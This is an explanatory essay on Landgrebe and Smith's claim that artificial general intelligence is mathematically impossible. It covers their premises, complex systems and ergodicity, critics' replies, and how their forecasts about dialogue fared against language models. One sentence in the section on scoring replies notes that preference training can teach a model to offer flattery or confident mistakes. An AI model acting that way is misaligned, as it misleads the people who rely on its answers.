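# Landgrebe and Smith's argument that artificial general intelligence is impossible, and how it has fared against language models

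## The book, its authors and its thesis

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could match human beings at all tasks that require intelligence, not just one such as chess or translation. Several of the largest AI companies have declared it their goal. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever achieve it, because human intelligence comes from a kind of system that no mathematics can describe well enough for a computer to reproduce.

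Landgrebe has a background in medicine, biochemistry and mathematics. He founded Cognotekt, a German company that has supplied AI systems for insurance claims, property management and medical billing since 2013. Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo who works on ontology, both as the philosophical study of what exists and as the practice of defining the kinds of things in a field precisely enough for databases to share them.

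Landgrebe and Smith first applied their reasoning to language in "Making AI Meaningful Again", which appeared online in 2019 and in the 2021 volume of the journal *Synthese*. The first edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, came out in paperback on 12 August 2022, though some citations give 2023, the year on the copyright page. A second edition followed at the end of April 2025. The publisher's blurb for it claims that the first edition appeared in the same week as ChatGPT, but OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, three and a half months after the paperback. The book's claims about conversation were therefore a forecast. Landgrebe and Smith did know GPT-3, OpenAI's text generator of 2020. In the University at Buffalo's announcement of 22 August 2022, *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world*, Smith said that GPT-3's errors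 made even its convincing outputs look like "nothing more than clever parlor tricks". The two restated their thesis in October 2026, in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

### The argument step by step

Landgrebe and Smith define AGI as an AI that either is at least as intelligent as human beings or copes about as adequately as they do with the problems of the world around them. Either condition is enough, so a machine could in principle qualify by its results without resembling a person on the inside.

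In the foreword Landgrebe and Smith number the steps of the argument, in a form they call somewhat simplified:

- A1. To build an AGI, engineers would need technology at least as intelligent as human beings. This follows from the definition.
- A2. The only way to engineer such technology is to emulate the human neurocognitive system (the brain and nervous system at work) in software.
- B1. To emulate a system's behaviour in software, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts that behaviour.
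- B2. Nobody can build a mathematical model of this sort for a complex system.
- B3. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
- B4. Therefore nobody can emulate it in software.
- C. Therefore AGI is impossible.

The argument depends mostly on A2 and B2. Many readers will accept B3, though Jonathan Simon (2023), a philosopher at the Université de Montréal who reviewed the book for *Dialectica*, doubts that a healthy brain is as chaotic as the argument requires.

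A2 rules out every other way to build AGI. In 2016 DeepMind showed that its program AlphaGo could beat leading players of the board game Go without emulating a Go player's nervous system. Landgrebe and Smith call this a stunning achievement, but hold that the method suits only a narrow set of problems, in confined settings where rules determine everything. Under A2, machines may beat people at one task after another by methods unlike ours, but only an emulation of the human nervous system would give them general ability. If A2 is false, the argument fails even if the brain can never be modelled.

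B2 is a claim about every possible model, including those nobody has yet invented. Landgrebe and Smith defend it by going through existing kinds of model, from neural networks to models of evolution and entropy, and explaining why each falls short. They accept that scientists can usefully model parts of complex systems, citing infectious diseases and the action of antibiotics as examples. But they rule out a model that is both "adequate" and "synoptic", meaning one that covers the whole system's behaviour and predicts it well enough for engineers to build a working emulation.

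Landgrebe and Smith then apply C to the Singularity, a supposed point after which the development of AI becomes irreversible and uncontrollable. Vernor Vinge introduced the term to AI in 1993, and Ray Kurzweil later popularised it. A Singularity would require an AI able to engineer a machine more intelligent than itself (D1). At least in the early stages, that AI would need human help, so it would have to persuade people to pursue a series of highly complex goals (D2). Only an AGI could achieve those goals (D3). The Singularity therefore requires an AGI (D4), and since AGI is impossible, so is the Singularity (E). D3 is a new premise that C does not support. Someone could accept that AGI is impossible and still suspect that a set of narrow systems, some good at engineering and others at persuasion, might be enough to achieve those goals.

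### Logic systems and complex systems

B2 and B3 depend on Landgrebe and Smith's distinction between logic systems and other systems. They define a logic system as one whose behaviour explicit equations can capture and predict, and they hold that every machine is one. *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence* (2021), a paper that preceded the book, gives the steam engine as an example. Its pistons repeat the same movements, and the driver regulates the locomotive's speed through the boiler pressure. A logic system has a fixed phase space, meaning that the variables needed to describe its possible states stay the same, and it behaves the same way in different surroundings. The solar system is also a logic system if one considers only gravity. If it were moved a few light weeks closer to the nearest stars, the planets would go on circling the sun as before.

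Their examples of complex systems include the weather and a group of children in a school playground. Patterns emerge among the children, but they can change at any moment and for any of an open-ended number of reasons, and an observer who watched for years would find no law governing them. Whether something counts as complex depends largely on which aspect of it one studies. Even the steam engine is complex once the heat escaping from its boiler is included.

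Simon explains the seven properties of complex systems that the authors list in the book, roughly as follows:

- Evolutionary character: elements, and whole kinds of element, appear and disappear, and the system's boundaries shift.
- Element-dependent interactions: how two elements affect each other depends on what kind of thing they are, as with the different proteins in a cell, whereas mass and velocity are enough to chart a Newtonian system.
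- Force overlay: the basic forces of physics act on the system together.
- Non-ergodicity: the average along one history need not equal the average over all possible histories.
- Drivenness: a reliable source of energy keeps the system from settling into equilibrium.
- Context dependence: the border between the system and its environment keeps changing, and so do the states open to the system.
- Chaos: small differences at the start may lead to large differences later.

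In the authors' view a single one of these is enough to make a system complex, and human intelligence has all seven.

A logic system can still be complicated. Landgrebe and Smith class GPT-3 as a logic system because it is an algorithm that runs on a computer, even though it has some 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. They classify all large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT, in the same way.

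An LLM is in effect a very long formula for continuing a text. Its developers split an enormous body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the network can continue almost any text plausibly. Developers then usually train it further, on people's ratings of its answers or on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems. When someone uses the finished model, its parameters normally stay fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the conversation so far, and the software picks a token, usually with an element of chance, adds it to the text and repeats the process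 until the answer is complete. Landgrebe and Smith insist that even statistical models like these behave deterministically once trained. The random pick qualifies that only a little, since the same input yields essentially the same probabilities each time.

### Three senses of "impossible"

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish technical, physical and mathematical impossibility. Something is technically impossible if today's technology cannot do it; their example in 2022 was controlled nuclear fusion that gives out more energy than it takes in. Something is physically impossible if it would break the laws of physics. They cite the scallop theorem, which the physicist Edward Purcell set out in 1977. They take it to mean that nothing can move forward by swimming in a highly viscous fluid, but it rules out only strokes that look the same when run backwards, like a scallop opening and closing its shell.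 Bacteria get around it by rotating their corkscrew-shaped tails. An impossibility result applies only where its conditions hold, and that includes B2.

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI impossible mainly in the mathematical sense, which means that a precisely stated problem has no solution and that better data, faster hardware or cleverer people would not help. Their clearest example is the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop.

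Landgrebe and Smith also compare AGI with a perpetual motion machine. They liken the hope that new mathematics might one day make complex systems tractable to the hope that new physics will permit perpetual motion. Making such systems tractable, they argue, would take discoveries more far-reaching than the differential calculus of Newton and Leibniz. They say that Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg concluded that no such advance would come, and they see no sign of one in current physics or mathematics.

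The comparison makes B2 seem better established than it is. Physicists rule out perpetual motion using general laws about energy and entropy that have held up in every test, and Turing's result has a proof that any student can check. The foreword supports B2 with a survey of known methods, the opinion of eminent physicists and the absence of a promising alternative. These may be good reasons to expect failure, but a proof would also have to cover methods that nobody has thought of.

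Landgrebe and Smith made a weaker claim in their 2021 paper than in the book. In the paper they wrote that engineers could not build the required agent "using the mathematics which exists today", but allowed that suitable methods might come if mathematics and physics changed fundamentally. In the book the claim became "not ever". In 2026 they again state that no machine will ever achieve AGI, on the grounds that they do not think the human mind can create mathematics that models complex systems as wholes.

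### What the thesis does not assert

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists, and their argument does not require a soul. They hold that mental events are physical events in the brain and obey the same laws as everything else. In 2026 they called their position "nomological monism" and described it as a version of strict materialism. In their view, the brain follows the laws of physics, but nobody can use those laws to predict what it will do. The argument does not depend on limits to computing power either, because a faster computer is of no use if no adequate model exists for it to run.

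They also expect a great deal from narrow AI, which handles a limited kind of task. In the foreword they call themselves "fervent optimists" about the kinds of AI that are achievable. They praise AI's successes in translation and image recognition, and devote the last chapter to what it can still do for industrial societies. They count language models as narrow AI, and in 2026 Landgrebe and Smith grant that these are very effective in software engineering when someone reviews the output carefully. They do not present AI as harmless, despite the book's subtitle, *Artificial Intelligence without Fear*. They quote the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who sees the more plausible danger in software that is not smart enough to avoid "wreaking havoc on complex human institutions".

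Landgrebe and Smith report that friendly audiences most often respond that they are repeating the mistake of earlier sceptics. The best known of these is Hubert Dreyfus, whose *What Computers Can't Do* appeared in 1972. Dreyfus attacked symbolic AI, the dominant approach of the time, in which programmers wrote knowledge down as logical rules. Drawing on the philosophy of Martin Heidegger, he argued that it was bound to fail because human thinking does not follow a logical pattern. Landgrebe and Smith think Dreyfus was right, but they base their own argument on the mathematics of complex systems. They also apply their conclusion beyond symbolic AI, to neural networks and any other type of AI software that anyone might invent.

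Landgrebe and Smith also state that engineers will never build a machine with the general cognitive performance of even a crow, a claim the University at Buffalo repeated in its announcement. In the 2021 paper they had extended the argument to bees and other arthropods, using the roboticist Rodney Brooks's standard that an artificial agent should move around in a changing environment and sense its surroundings well enough to maintain itself and reproduce. Fluency in language does not count toward that standard. The crow claim is less precise. It depends on the word "general", since machines already outperform crows at particular tasks such as chess, and neither the foreword nor the announcement names a test that would show a machine had matched a crow. A language model that can explain a contract but has no body with which to find food is hard to rank against animals.

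## Whether the mathematics of complex systems rules out AGI

Landgrebe and Smith's thesis is mathematical only if premise B2, that nobody can model a complex system well enough to emulate it, is also mathematical. In October 2026 they gave what they call the formal core of their case for B2. They singled out non-ergodicity from their seven properties of complex systems and argued that it undermines the assumption that machine learning depends on.

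### Ergodicity and Peters's gamble

A system is ergodic if its possible states do not fall into separate regions that it never leaves. In the standard notation, T is the rule that moves the system one step forward, and μ gives the probability of each set of states. The system is ergodic if every set that it can neither enter nor leave has a probability of 0 or 1. George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average of a quantity f along almost any single history approaches the average over all states:

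(1/n) × [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows

A process is non-ergodic with respect to f if the average over time never settles, or settles on a different value. Landgrebe and Smith's example of an ergodic system is a bottle of water in perfect equilibrium, where over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle. This stops being true if someone shakes or heats the bottle.

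They illustrate non-ergodicity with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. A player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. Averaged over all possible players, wealth grows by 5% a round, since ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a player who keeps going will see about as many heads as tails, and so will lose about 5% a round (√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949). After 100 rounds, the mean is about 131 times the stake (1.05¹⁰⁰), while the typical player has about 0.5% of the stake left (0.9⁵⁰). A few very lucky players raise the mean. Only about one in a hundred finishes at or above it, and about 86% lose money.

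The process is non-ergodic but easy to model, since anyone can calculate the exact probability of every outcome after any number of rounds. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (Peters and Gell-Mann, 2014) analyses the same gamble and shows how to find an ergodic quantity in it. That quantity is the change in the logarithm of wealth, which rises by about 0.405 or falls by about 0.511 each round. The average change along one history converges to the expected value, about −0.053. If each toss instead adds 50 cents or takes away 40, however rich the player is, the ergodic quantity is the change in dollars. Wealth itself is non-ergodic in both versions.

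Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and answer that the example "does not generalise to real complex systems", because those systems lack the recurrent patterns that make the gamble tractable. That may well be true of many complex systems, but it means the obstacle is irregularity rather than non-ergodicity, and they offer no theorem about irregularity. Irregularity is also a matter of degree. Landgrebe and Smith accept that LLMs produce mostly correct syntax, so at least part of human behaviour is regular enough for a machine to learn.

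### From training data to "no guarantee"

The link to machine learning runs through two quantities. Suppose that a program f receives an input x to which the right answer is y, and that a loss function ℓ measures how wrong f(x) is. The empirical risk is the average loss on the n examples that the developers have:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The true risk is the expected loss over the whole distribution D from which the examples come:

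R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from D

Training reduces the empirical risk, but users care about the true risk. Statistical learning theory can limit the gap between the two when there are enough independent examples from D. That guarantee no longer applies under distribution shift, when the program receives data from a distribution D₁ that differs from the training distribution D₀. Landgrebe and Smith write the condition as D₁ ∪ D₀ ≠ D₀, which makes most sense as a statement about possible cases, meaning that some situations that arise in use could never have appeared in training. They argue that this condition will always hold for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic.

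But non-ergodicity and distribution shift are different. If a developer trains a program on the records of a thousand players of Peters's gamble, the next thousand players come from the same distribution, although their wealth is non-ergodic. Conversely, swapping a fair coin for a biased one causes a distribution shift, although the tosses of each coin are ergodic. Non-ergodicity causes the problem the authors describe when a developer has seen only one history, or a few, and has to predict others.

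In *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) examined how neural networks handle non-ergodic data. They trained transformers, the type of network behind LLMs, on sequences of coin tosses. For each sequence they drew one coin from a bag of coins with different biases, so no single sequence was representative of the whole. A trained network has no advance information about which coin was drawn, but its predictions improve as it processes more tosses. With very many coins, the theory predicts an excess uncertainty of about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ tosses, so doubling the number of tosses halves it. The networks' measured losses approached the predicted curves.

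Riechers and colleagues regard text from the internet as non-ergodic in the same sense. Some pages are about Mr Dursley and others about Mr Wonka, and a good predictor has to infer which kind of page it has been given. Non-ergodicity therefore does not by itself prevent learning, and here it is why a network benefits from learning to adapt. But the training and test sequences came from the same bag of coins, which never changed, so the experiments do not test Landgrebe and Smith's main worry, which is about situations of a kind that the training data did not contain.

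The theory offers no guarantee that a program will succeed in new situations, but that does not prove it will fail. Suppose a program learns addition from sums of three-digit numbers and is then given five-digit ones. It will be right if it has learned the rule for carrying and wrong if it has only memorised answers. The theory gives no guarantee in either case. To conclude from this that AGI is impossible, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that every program anyone could train will fail in new situations, and they cannot show that with the risk formulas.

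Walid Saba, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, gives the best reason to expect trouble anyway. In a favourable review for the *Journal of Knowledge Structures & Systems* (2022), he called the book perhaps the strongest argument ever made against human-level AI. He stresses that, outside narrow domains, a system partly shapes the environment it has to predict. Once there are many self-driving cars, their collective behaviour may change the rules of the road, so data from before their arrival no longer describe the traffic. More of the old data would not help, because deploying the cars causes the change. This is a strong argument against training a system only once, but a weaker one against a system that keeps learning or that its developers keep retraining. Human drivers face the same feedback, since other drivers react to them too.

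### How people cope

People also learn from a finite past and act in a changing world. If the risk formulas ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would seem to rule it out in brains as well. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", although nobody can model those processes mathematically. They call this ability intelligence.

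"Without any preparation" is an exaggeration. A person meets a new situation after years of childhood, and in 2024 Landgrebe and Smith described intelligence as the result of billions of years of evolution. More importantly, the answer does not support A2, the premise that only an emulation of the human nervous system could produce AGI. If brains cope with surroundings that nobody can model, coping does not require an adequate and synoptic model of those surroundings. A machine might also manage without one. The answer rules this out only by assuming that nothing but a brain or a faithful copy of a brain can do so, which is what A2 asserts.

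Landgrebe and Smith would object that a computer, unlike a brain, can only execute algorithms, and algorithms implement mathematical models. But this objection uses "model" to mean the mathematical rule that every program follows, whereas B2 uses it to mean a description that predicts how another system will behave. A chess program follows exact rules and needs no model of its opponent's brain.

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, finds a similar ambiguity in the word "cope". He reconstructs the argument in Landgrebe and Smith's 2021 paper as follows. Some complex systems have no adequate and synoptic computational model. People cope. If their brains were computers, they could cope only by modelling some of those systems. Therefore their brains are not computers.

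Simon argues that people do not cope if coping means doing as well as someone who had such models. They cannot tell whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. If coping means getting by with rules of thumb in this way, nobody has shown that computation is insufficient for it. In his *Dialectica* review, Simon adds that computer models of hurricanes, though imperfect, are arguably the best tools people have for coping with hurricanes.

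Landgrebe and Smith replied in 2024 that their book did not make this argument, and they agreed that it was flawed. They also called its opening premise false, which must be a slip, because that premise is a weaker version of B2. Their 2026 answer about brains still resembles the argument they disowned. It contrasts people, who respond adequately to a non-ergodic world, with computers, which supposedly cannot because the models are missing. Simon's question about how well people cope applies to this answer too.

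### How good an emulation must be

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who is Smith's colleague at Buffalo, thinks the book sets the standard too high. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) quotes the book's demand that self-driving cars have the sort of reliability "that can be provided by mathematical proof", although there is no such proof for human drivers. In his view, a self-driving car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some were of new kinds. Likewise, an AGI would only have to come within the range of human ability, and an imperfect emulation might achieve that.

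Landgrebe and Smith answered that their argument does not depend on perfection. They said that nobody can model any complex system, not even the one that lets a foraging parrot master a new situation at the first attempt, so nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence even roughly. The book's definitions partly support this answer, because they count a model as adequate if its errors do not matter for its purpose. But Landgrebe and Smith then need a reason why no model could be adequate for performing about as well as a person, and the fact that nobody understands the parrot does not provide one.

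Landgrebe and Smith write in their book, in a passage that Rapaport quotes, that any approximation of a complex system will "deviate exponentially from reality". This is a serious obstacle to forecasting what one particular system will do, but Simon points out that building another system of the same type is a different task. Meteorologists cannot say exactly which houses a hurricane will hit, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, a program might fail to predict a person's next decision and still have human-level intelligence. Simon compares such a program to a 1980s drum machine, whose timing was too coarse to reproduce a human drummer's but which still made music. He claims only that the difficulty of copying one brain leaves open whether AGI is possible. Landgrebe and Smith did not address the distinction between predicting a system and building one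 like it in their 2024 reply.

The book also contains a short deductive argument that, if sound, would rule out AGI. Any program is a combination of basic computable functions, and when it runs it becomes a process of the computer, which is a logic system. So a program can only be a model of a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses a model with the thing it represents. His counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple, fixed rules about their neighbours. To find out what a pattern will do, one generally has to run it. In *Dialectica*, Simon suggests that neural networks may have some of the seven properties during training, because their parameters evolve and the training process is non-ergodic, often getting stuck in one region of possible solutions.

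Landgrebe and Smith replied that such programs mimic some of the output of complex systems without being complex systems, just as ChatGPT's output resembles a human's. They concede a good deal here, because adequate results are enough for AGI under their own definition, and they have not shown that only a complex system can produce them.

Saba, despite his praise, also doubts that engineers must be able to model whatever they build. A programmer can write a LISP program that changes its own behaviour while it runs. Turing's proof about the halting problem means that no general method can predict what all such programs will do, yet they run on ordinary computers. Landgrebe and Smith use this theorem as their clearest example of mathematical impossibility, but the programs it covers also show that people can build what they cannot predict. Landgrebe and Smith came close to granting this in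 2024, when they told other critics that engineers need a way to test a machine but that the test need not be mathematical. Their example was tyres, which manufacturers make reliably even though, they said, there is no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car or an aircraft through friction.

### Universal approximation and the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith respond to two theoretical arguments made by defenders of AGI. One rests on theorems that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White published in 1989. They proved that a large enough neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, staying within any chosen margin of error, however small, everywhere in the region. Defenders argue that if intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to responses,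 some network can represent it.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that although the theorem guarantees that suitable parameters exist, training on finite data may never find them. They are right, so the theorem does not prove that AGI is achievable. They add that the theorem covers only bounded regions, whereas the situations people face are open-ended, and that it assumes a stable target function. The point about stability is weaker than it looks, because a fixed function can produce changing behaviour if its input includes what has happened so far. The networks of Riechers and colleagues, for example, adjusted to whichever coin they were given without any change to their parameters.

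Simon complains that the book sometimes treats the universal approximation theorem as a limitation, as if it showed that neural networks merely fit curves, when it shows how much curve fitting can cover. By 2026 Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity to represent functions "is not the bottleneck". The theorem removes one ground for calling AGI impossible, that neural networks are too limited a kind of formula, but whether anyone can train the right network remains open.

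The other argument comes from physics. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), by an anonymous reader of that blog, had already raised it against the first edition. The original Church-Turing thesis of 1936 holds that a Turing machine, an idealised computer, can compute whatever a person could work out by following mechanical rules. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger principle about the physical world, that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, since a classical one cannot simulate quantum systems exactly. If the brain is a finitely realisable physical system, a computer could in principle simulate it.

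Landgrebe and Smith note that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, and that a simulation needs equations and a starting state. For a brain, that would mean specifying the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain exchanges energy and information. Both points are sound. If the principle is true, physics does not forbid a simulated brain, but people still might not be able to collect the data for one. But only a replica of a particular brain would need a record of every particle. An emulation of the general type Simon has in mind might need far less.

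Landgrebe and Smith's last objection is that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment, because it would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. But a living brain also follows a single trajectory and cannot predict its environment. If the simulation behaved as that brain does, it would count as an AGI under their definition.

### From "a priori" to "in practice"

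Landgrebe and Smith end their case against the physical argument by saying that simulability in principle is compatible with the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models. They were bolder in 2022, when they called AGI impossible "for a priori reasons of mathematics", as Rapaport quotes them. In the fuller quotation in Astral Codex Ten, they explicitly rule out shortcomings in "human brains" as the reason. Smith sounded less certain when he spoke to the University at Buffalo that August. He said that success would take a revolution in mathematics and added, "We are not holding our breath", a phrase people use for things they think unlikely rather than things they have proved impossible.

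In 2024 Landgrebe and Smith gave a different reason. They wrote that human mathematics can describe only regularities, and they traced this limit to the foundations of human mathematical skill, which they considered almost certainly biological. This attributes the limit to a shortcoming in human brains, an explanation the book had ruled out. Such a limit would not apply to a mathematician with a different biology. In 2026 they extended their doubts about the human mind to models that people build with optimisation algorithms, such as LLMs. They presented these doubts as their opinion and did not derive them from the definitions of ergodicity or risk.

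The publisher's description of Landgrebe and Smith's second edition calls AGI "for mathematical reasons impossible", and the abstract of the 2026 paper still calls it "mathematically impossible". Rapaport separates two claims this could mean. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no currently known method can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no method ever could. He argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert the Logical Cannot in the book but support only the Epistemic Cannot. Their later wording has moved towards the Epistemic Cannot.

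To prove the second claim, someone would have to define a class of models and a standard of adequacy, then show that no model in the class can meet the standard. Some of the material for such a proof may exist. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that the wave equation can have a solution that no computer can calculate, even when the starting conditions are computable. Simon cites results of this kind. He would be surprised if every complex system had a computable model that was adequate and synoptic, and he grants Landgrebe and Smith that premise for the sake of argument. But nobody has shown that a machine would have to solve an uncomputable problem to be as intelligent as a person. Without that step, AGI has not been shown to be mathematically impossible in the way that a general solution to the halting problem is. B2 is a prediction about what mathematicians and engineers will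 manage to do, and the performance of machines is evidence for or against it.

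## What they said machines could not do in conversation, and what happened

Landgrebe and Smith made their most checkable predictions about conversation. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, they argued that no mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue, so no program can implement one. Since an AGI would have to emulate human dialogue, they concluded that AGI is impossible. They dated the paper 2 December 2019, almost exactly three years before ChatGPT was released.

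### Why dialogue carries so much weight

Landgrebe and Smith treat dialogue as necessary for AGI mostly for practical reasons. A robot that moves goods has to understand people's instructions and warnings. A machine that processes insurance claims has to understand the documents. A machine that talks to customers has to help them get what they want, whatever the topic, without making them adapt to the machine. The reviewer for Astral Codex Ten points out that in their book Landgrebe and Smith also treat mastery of language as sufficient for AGI, which means that a machine that mastered conversation would have to count as an AGI.

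In 2019 they set four criteria for such a machine:

- It can hold a conversation of any length, and the human partner can pursue their own aims without the special effort that talking to a machine usually takes.
- It does more than react to questions and takes part as a person would, which includes taking the initiative.
- It converses in speech.
- It sees its partner and responds to gestures and facial expressions.

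Landgrebe and Smith chose these criteria because they did not think AGI could usefully be judged by Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages. No text-only result could satisfy them, and they made this clear years before LLMs succeeded. But they offered the four criteria as strong evidence of AGI, and a machine could fail some of them and still be intelligent. A blind person cannot meet the fourth, and most people can talk by telephone without seeing each other.

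### The three hurdles

Landgrebe and Smith named three hurdles they considered insurmountable. They argued that human dialogue does not fit any known type of mathematical model, that nobody could ever collect enough examples to train a machine, and that a record of people's words lacks much of their meaning because people leave it implicit.

They illustrate the modelling problem with a conversation between Mary and Jack. In the seventh exchange, Mary says something that Jack can understand only by recalling the third. Her remark also reminds him of an experience she knows nothing about, so his answer makes sense to him but surprises her. Such a conversation lacks the Markov property, which means the next step depends on more than the step before it.

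This rules out simple models that look back only one step. But an LLM's input is the whole conversation so far, up to a length limit, so it still has the third exchange when it processes the seventh. Any process has the Markov property if its current state includes its full history, although the state then grows with every turn.

Landgrebe and Smith also call each utterance "erratic" and compare it to the decay of a radioactive atom, which is unrelated to anything that came before. This does not fit their own example, because Jack's answer depends on the third exchange and his memories. Elsewhere in the paper they give radioactive decay as an example of a process that differential equations describe well. Physicists can predict how a large number of atoms will behave, though not when any one atom will decay.

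Jack's private memory is a better example of the problem of implicit meaning, since no transcript contains it. But Mary has no access to it either, and she continues the conversation by guessing or asking. Landgrebe and Smith accept that speakers know only partly how others interpret them, and that a misunderstanding can last for an entire conversation. A machine would have to handle talking with Jack about as well as Mary does, which does not require access to his memories.

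### More conversations than stars

In 2024, Landgrebe and Smith supported the claim about data with a counting argument. They wrote that possible conversations outnumber the stars in our galaxy after very few exchanges, and the stars in the universe after a few more. They concluded that nobody could obtain the data needed to train a model for conversation.

The count is plausible. If each turn allows 1,000 replies, four turns allow a trillion (1,000⁴) conversations, while the Milky Way has perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars. Eight turns allow 10²⁴ conversations. No developer could list them all with a suitable reply to each, and GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would not be enough to store even the four-turn ones.

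But machine learning relies on generalising from a sample, and the number of possible inputs does not determine whether that works. Suppose a developer uses n independent examples to choose among H candidate programs, and that each mistake costs between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on the examples differs from the true expected loss, for every candidate, by no more than:

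√(ln(2H/δ) / 2n)

With a million candidates, 100,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the gap is at most about 0.01. The number of possible conversations does not appear in the formula, so the bound holds even if there are infinitely many. The bound assumes no distribution shift, and for a network as large as GPT-3 it is too loose to guarantee anything useful. But it does show that a huge number of possible conversations is not enough to make learning impossible.

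Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than any program could examine, yet AlphaGo played well in positions it had never encountered. Landgrebe and Smith can fairly reply that Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, but that is a different argument, about whether anyone can score a conversation.

### Scoring a reply

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that developers could not use this method to build convincing dialogue systems, because a conversation has no winner and nothing to score. The attempts they knew of supported their claim. Microsoft designed its Chinese chatbot XiaoIce to maximize the number of turns per session, which rewards long conversations whether or not they are good. Another team rewarded replies that were not dull or repetitive, and Landgrebe and Smith called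 the results "appalling".

Developers solved the problem by asking people to compare replies and training a second network to predict which replies people would prefer. The second network can score any number of new replies automatically. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used this method on GPT-2 in September 2019, three months before Landgrebe and Smith's paper, but to continue and summarise texts rather than to converse. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues, also at OpenAI, used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions. Evaluators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT.

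The claim about reinforcement learning was therefore wrong. Landgrebe and Smith were right that nobody can write a formula for a good conversation, but developers did not need one. Their worry about meaningful rewards still has some basis, because the method trains a model to give answers that people like, and people sometimes like flattery or a confident mistake.

### Pronouns, facts and customer requests

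Landgrebe and Smith argued that a machine would usually lack the context to work out what a pronoun refers to. In one example, some people catch "a lot of fish in the stream, but one of them died", and the machine has to decide whether a fish or a person died. In another, "The salmon caught the smelt because it was quick", but the otter caught "it" because "it was slow". They take the salmon to be both the quick animal and the slow one, and argue that a machine would need to know how these species hunt. They thought the machine would need a library of contexts prepared in advance, and that nobody could build one for open conversation.

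These sentences make poor test questions because readers can disagree about the answers. Landgrebe and Smith admit that the slow animal might be the smelt. The Winograd Schema Challenge, which the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011, uses sentences with clear answers. In "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes "it" the suitcase. By the end of 2019, Keisuke Sakaguchi and colleagues had a model that answered about 90% of such questions correctly. GPT-3 did about as well in 2020 without special training, and neither model had a library of contexts. OpenAI found that 45% of the questions overlapped with GPT-3's training text, a case of benchmark contamination, but GPT-3 scored less than three points lower on the rest.

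Landgrebe and Smith also cited GPT-2, which answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly. A typical question was which US state is largest by land mass. The figure was accurate for that early model, but GPT-3 answered about 30% of questions from the same collection correctly the following year, when given a few examples.

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith wrote that machines would not learn to speak as people do even with orders of magnitude more data than Google Translate had used. They called it "magical thinking" to expect the ability to emerge once storage and computing power passed some threshold. Developers then greatly increased data and computing power, and much of the improvement in conversation came from this. The chapter *Why Machines will Not Master Human Language*, in their 2022 book, kept the negative forecast. In 2024 they summarised the chapter's account of GPT, saying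 that such models compute the most likely continuation of a text and can produce correct syntax across a wide variety of subjects.

Their one optimistic forecast turned out to be cautious. They expected systems that answer questions and complete tasks to satisfy "a double-digit percentage of customer requests" in the medium term. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. That figure is Klarna's own and includes chats that may not have satisfied the customer. In 2025 Klarna started recruiting people for customer service again after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered. The blurb for Landgrebe and Smith's second edition still includes the question of why talking to a bank's computers on the telephone is so unsatisfactory.

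### Whether people can spot the machine

In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith saw two major flaws in social chatbots. The programs gave bland replies such as "I'm OK", because their training data contained so many of them, and they became less coherent as a conversation went on. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that either flaw would make anyone realise immediately that they were not talking to a human being.

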